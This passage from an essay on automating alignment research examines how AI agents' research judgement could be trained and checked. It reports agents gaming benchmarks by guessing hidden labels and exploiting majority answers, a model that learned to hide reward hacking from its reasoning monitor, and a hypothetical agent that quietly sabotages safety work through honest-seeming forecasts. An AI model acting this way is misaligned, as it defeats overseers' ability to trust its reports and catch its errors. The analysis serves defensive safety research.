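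Rewarding an agent for good benchmark scores could even teach it the wrong hunch. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models write down what they intend to do. An agent might learn that detectors that look for these admissions do best, and it would be right about every model it had tested. A detector built on that hunch would then fail on the first model that lied without writing down its intentions. In most sciences, a later experiment would correct the mistake with little harm done, but here people might discover it only after they had trusted the detector and released the model.

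### What automated researchers have done

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic described a team of AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents' problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which stands in for people supervising an AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

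If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong one would be right 80 per cent of the time with correct labels, a score of 0.5 means the strong model reaches 70 per cent. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' success didn't fully carry over to other settings. One of their best methods improved a production-scale Anthropic model by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model. They worked out some hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose.

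A second Anthropic experiment came closer to everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw its benchmark scores and tried again. The best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy, the smallest improvement, 82 per cent for deception and 96 per cent for reward hacking, the largest. The improvements also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

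Chen and colleagues then paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

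Their next comparison is more relevant to judgement. They started 30 runs from a human-written idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. It seems safer to conclude only that an agent's first hunch hardly matters when it can try 150 methods, because it can soon use the scores to correct that hunch. The experiment doesn't show how well the agent would choose if it had only two attempts. People had also picked the ten failures and the benchmarks, so the 1,601 methods that the agents tried are no evidence about whether those were the right problems.

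Wen and colleagues ask whether a researcher needs taste, or just a wide variety of ideas. Their agents did better when each started from a different direction, and otherwise converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues, however, found no link between the variety of ideas and progress, and giving five agents five different human-written directions didn't help either. In their sycophancy runs, 98 per cent of the methods followed the approach of one 2023 paper. Variety can replace judgement only where trials are quick. At half an hour each, 150 trials take about three days of computing, but if each trial had to follow a model through two weeks of work, running them one after another would take nearly six years.

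Chen and colleagues also tried using a slightly weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on an automated audit. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 per cent. This is only slightly encouraging for the last row of the timetable, because the two models are almost equally capable and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that supplied its final score.

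### Learning from experimental outcomes

None of these experiments trained the agents' judgement. The scores guided a search, and each agent kept notes on what had worked, but the underlying model did not change. Wen and colleagues suggest using the agents' logs to train future ones. This is untested for alignment work but a good idea, because the logs include the dead ends that published papers leave out. Earlier work on language processing also showed that models can learn to predict which of two ideas will score better.

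The likely failure is reward hacking. A detector could score well by relying on length if the false reports in its test set are longer than the honest ones. To defend against cheating, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark completely, had a separate model read the code before each run, and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. They caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

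### Learning from citations

The work on scientific taste showed that models can learn to predict citations, and there are millions of papers to learn from. But citations for the detector would arrive years too late, so the agent would have to rely on what it had learned from older papers on other problems.

A model trained on citations might also learn what is fashionable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physics, when most physicists wrongly believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. A model trained on the citations of the 1870s would have learned to prefer research on the aether. Alignment is a young field with few experts, so a popular assumption could easily dominate its citations too. Citations may help an agent find what to read, but nobody has shown that they help it choose alignment projects that work.

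### Learning from expert preferences

Experts can rate a proposal in an afternoon, and they can rate conceptual arguments that no experiment can settle. But an agent trained on their ratings may learn what sounds convincing to them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an agent's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 papers. Ten are obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and ten are subtle ones, which they catch 10 per cent of the time. Reviewers therefore find about ten of the 20. Training then removes nine of the obvious mistakes but none of the subtle ones, because reviewers rarely penalised those. Reviewers now find only about two mistakes, so the agent seems five times as careful, but about nine mistakes still get past them, compared with ten before.

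Real training wouldn't separate the two kinds so neatly, and fixing obvious mistakes is still worth doing. But expert approval is a poor signal for decisions that experts judge badly, and earlier experiments showed that these include comparing untested ideas.

### Learning from registered forecasts

An agent can also state, before an experiment, how likely it is to succeed, and get a score afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Kanke used for models' forecasts:

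Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the agent's forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the detector passes the test and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. If the agent gives the detector a 0.9 chance of passing and it fails, the forecast scores 0.81. A forecast of 0.6 would have scored 0.36. If the detector passes, the two forecasts score 0.01 and 0.16.

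The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises false conviction. Suppose the agent's real belief is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while claiming 0.9 to sound impressive gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The agent gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. It doesn't have to give reasons, so the Brier score can also train a hunch directly.

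An agent that chooses its own experiments could still get an excellent score by running ones with obvious results. It could also make its forecasts come true, for example by predicting failure and then doing the work badly. Both problems would shrink if someone else picked the experiments that count towards the score and a different agent ran them. This is an inference from how the score works, and nobody has tested it on alignment agents. Chen and colleagues tested a related precaution, in which agents had to describe each method in a short paper before training began and the system froze the text so they couldn't revise it after seeing the result.

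A deeper limit is that forecasts can only be about what people will eventually measure. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. They warn that such training is no better than the tests. If the tests miss a kind of dishonesty, an agent can predict their results perfectly without learning anything about that kind of dishonesty.

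Of the four signals, forecasts scored against real outcomes look like the best way to train hunches about experiments. The scores reward accuracy instead of popularity and arrive within days. Chen and colleagues propose training forecasters so that researchers can save expensive experiments for the most promising ideas. The proposal still needs to be tested in alignment research, and it does not address how to train judgement about problems whose outcomes nobody can measure.

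### How much of alignment research is checkable?

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that we can. He compares conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, with two kinds of work that are easier to evaluate. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts.

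Carlsmith argues that a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. They could therefore automate it first, then use a huge amount of automated labour to improve the tools for checking everything else. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies face similar evaluation problems elsewhere and have commercial reasons to solve them.

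The Anthropic experiments support the first half of his argument by showing that agents can already make fast progress when alignment work has a score. But Anthropic still calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended work.

The checkable part of the detector work is hard to separate from the rest. An agent could do all the measurable work perfectly and still produce a detector for the wrong thing. Anyone can count how many known lies the detector catches, but the value of that count depends on a conceptual question, which is whether those lies resemble the ones a much more capable model would tell. Someone also has to decide what counts as a misreport. If a model gives a plausible reason for its choice when something else inside it made the difference, it may have lied, or it may not know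 the real reason.

One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that this makes alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research. Capabilities research is ultimately judged by objective measures such as revenue, and a company that makes a mistake can try again. Alignment research relies on human judgement that may be wrong, and a mistake may be permanent. The objection is strong when the question is whether to trust a new kind of model, but much weaker for the detector's everyday development, where the record of what a model did is as objective as revenue.

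Some of the conceptual part can be made testable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the answers exist but the agents don't know them. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of each generation of AI from what people knew about the previous one. Similarly, an agent could build its detector using only models from 2024 and then test it on models from 2026, which would cut the wait from years to days. These are all proposals, and they assume that the next generation will differ from the present one roughly as past generations differed from each other, which might stop being true when models learn to hide things.

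### When to act on an AI's hunch

Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate a piece of research directly or evaluate the process that produced it. An unexplained hunch gives them almost nothing to evaluate directly. If an agent says only that one detector design "looks promising", evaluators have to check how good its earlier hunches were.

A track record is useful only for decisions like the ones in it. If an agent's 500 forecasts about training runs scored well, that is some reason to trust its forecast about the next run, but not its judgement about which problem the field should work on. Agreement between agents can also be misleading, because copies of one model share its blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about safety evidence, using the example of ten papers that all rest on one unproven assumption.

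A shared assumption can make several reassuring papers much weaker evidence than they seem. As an invented example, suppose people begin with a 50 per cent suspicion that a model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Each of ten papers has an 80 per cent chance of looking reassuring if the model is safe and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. If all ten look reassuring and their errors are independent, the suspicion falls to 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case each paper has an 80 per cent chance of looking reassuring even if the model is dangerous. The suspicion then falls only to about 9 per cent. If ten copies of an agent all like the same project, their agreement is likewise weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would be.

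Asking an agent for its reasons helps if they lead to something people can check. For example, "This design should work because false reports leave a trace in the model's middle layers" suggests an experiment. But the reasons may not be what produced the hunch, and an agent that has learned to please reviewers will be good at supplying them. Wen and colleagues also found that many ideas that sounded principled did not work. An unexplained hunch from an agent whose past hunches were often right may therefore be a better bet than an eloquently argued one from an agent with no record.

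The sensible response to most hunches is a small test. Suppose an agent likes ten detector designs, two of which would work, and a full trial of each takes 1,000 hours of computing. Running all ten trials would take 10,000 hours and produce two successes. Suppose instead that the agent first runs a 50-hour pilot of each design, which passes 80 per cent of the good designs and 20 per cent of the bad ones. An average of 3.2 designs would then go on to full trials. The pilots and trials together would take 3,700 hours for an average of 1.6 successes, which is less than half as much computing per success. However, the pilots would reject one good design in five, on average.

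There is some evidence that agents can do this for themselves. In Wen and colleagues' development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full experiments, while agents without one designed quick tests first and did better. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Quick tests offer less protection if the agent has the wrong aims. Carlsmith discusses AIs that secretly seek power and either sabotage research or withhold good work. An agent that wanted later models to escape detection could forecast honestly for a year, build up an excellent Brier score, and then report a bad feeling about the one design that would have worked, all without falsifying anything. Rejected designs, like the topics Kenneth Arrow steered his students away from, rarely get tried, so people seldom find out that rejecting them was a mistake.

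People could test a random sample of the designs an agent rejects, but the sample would need to be large. If an agent rejects 100 designs, five of them dishonestly, a random check of ten has a 58 per cent chance of including none of the five. It might be better to let an agent's hunch that an idea is promising justify a small test, but to require reasons that a person has checked, or a second opinion from a model with different training, before dropping a line of safety research. This recommendation rests on reasoning about how sabotage could work, and no experiment has compared it with the alternatives.

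AI agents can push research in a bad direction without bad intentions. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage for most of their argument, and they count steering a body of research among the important tasks that people supervise badly. Anthropic reports on its blog that teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, so adding agents is not a safeguard by itself.

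### The risk of training away doubt

An agent working on the detector might write in its notes, "I don't trust this benchmark" or "this result may be a fluke". Training might penalize such notes, because raters tend to like confident work and a developer might prefer an agent that doesn't dither. But the penalty could stop the agent from writing down its doubts without fixing any problem with the benchmark or the result.

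Google saw something like this when it accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, the model's use of words related to reward hacking fell by 61 per cent, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

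If the model hacked 100 times at the start, the 26 per cent rise would bring that to 126 by the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 hacks and about 80 of the later 126. Someone who read only its reasoning would think that hacking had become slightly less common, even though the number of hacks it didn't mention had risen from about 11 to about 46.

In a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is probably why the penalised model stopped mentioning them. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

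The run measured talk about shortcuts, so applying its result to expressions of doubt is an inference, though a reasonable one. Both alert people that something may be wrong, and a model can leave out either without changing what it does. When steering towards desperation made Claude cheat more, its reasoning sometimes still looked composed. But training Gemma to write calmly also reduced its internal signs of distress, so training doesn't always just hide a state. Developers would have to look inside the model to find out whether training had reduced a state or only hidden it.

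Rewarding doubt wouldn't solve the problem either. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents responded to criticism of their papers by adding caveats and carrying on as before, and an agent that earned credit for sounding unsure would probably add more. It seems better to leave the agent's working notes unscored and ask for a separate forecast, graded with a Brier score. Google already avoids penalising reasoning, but combining this with scored forecasts is untested. The combination would let people compare what an agent writes with what it predicts. If an agent wrote a confident paper about the new detector but forecast only a 30 per cent chance that another team would be able to repeat the result, people would have a good reason to reread the paper.
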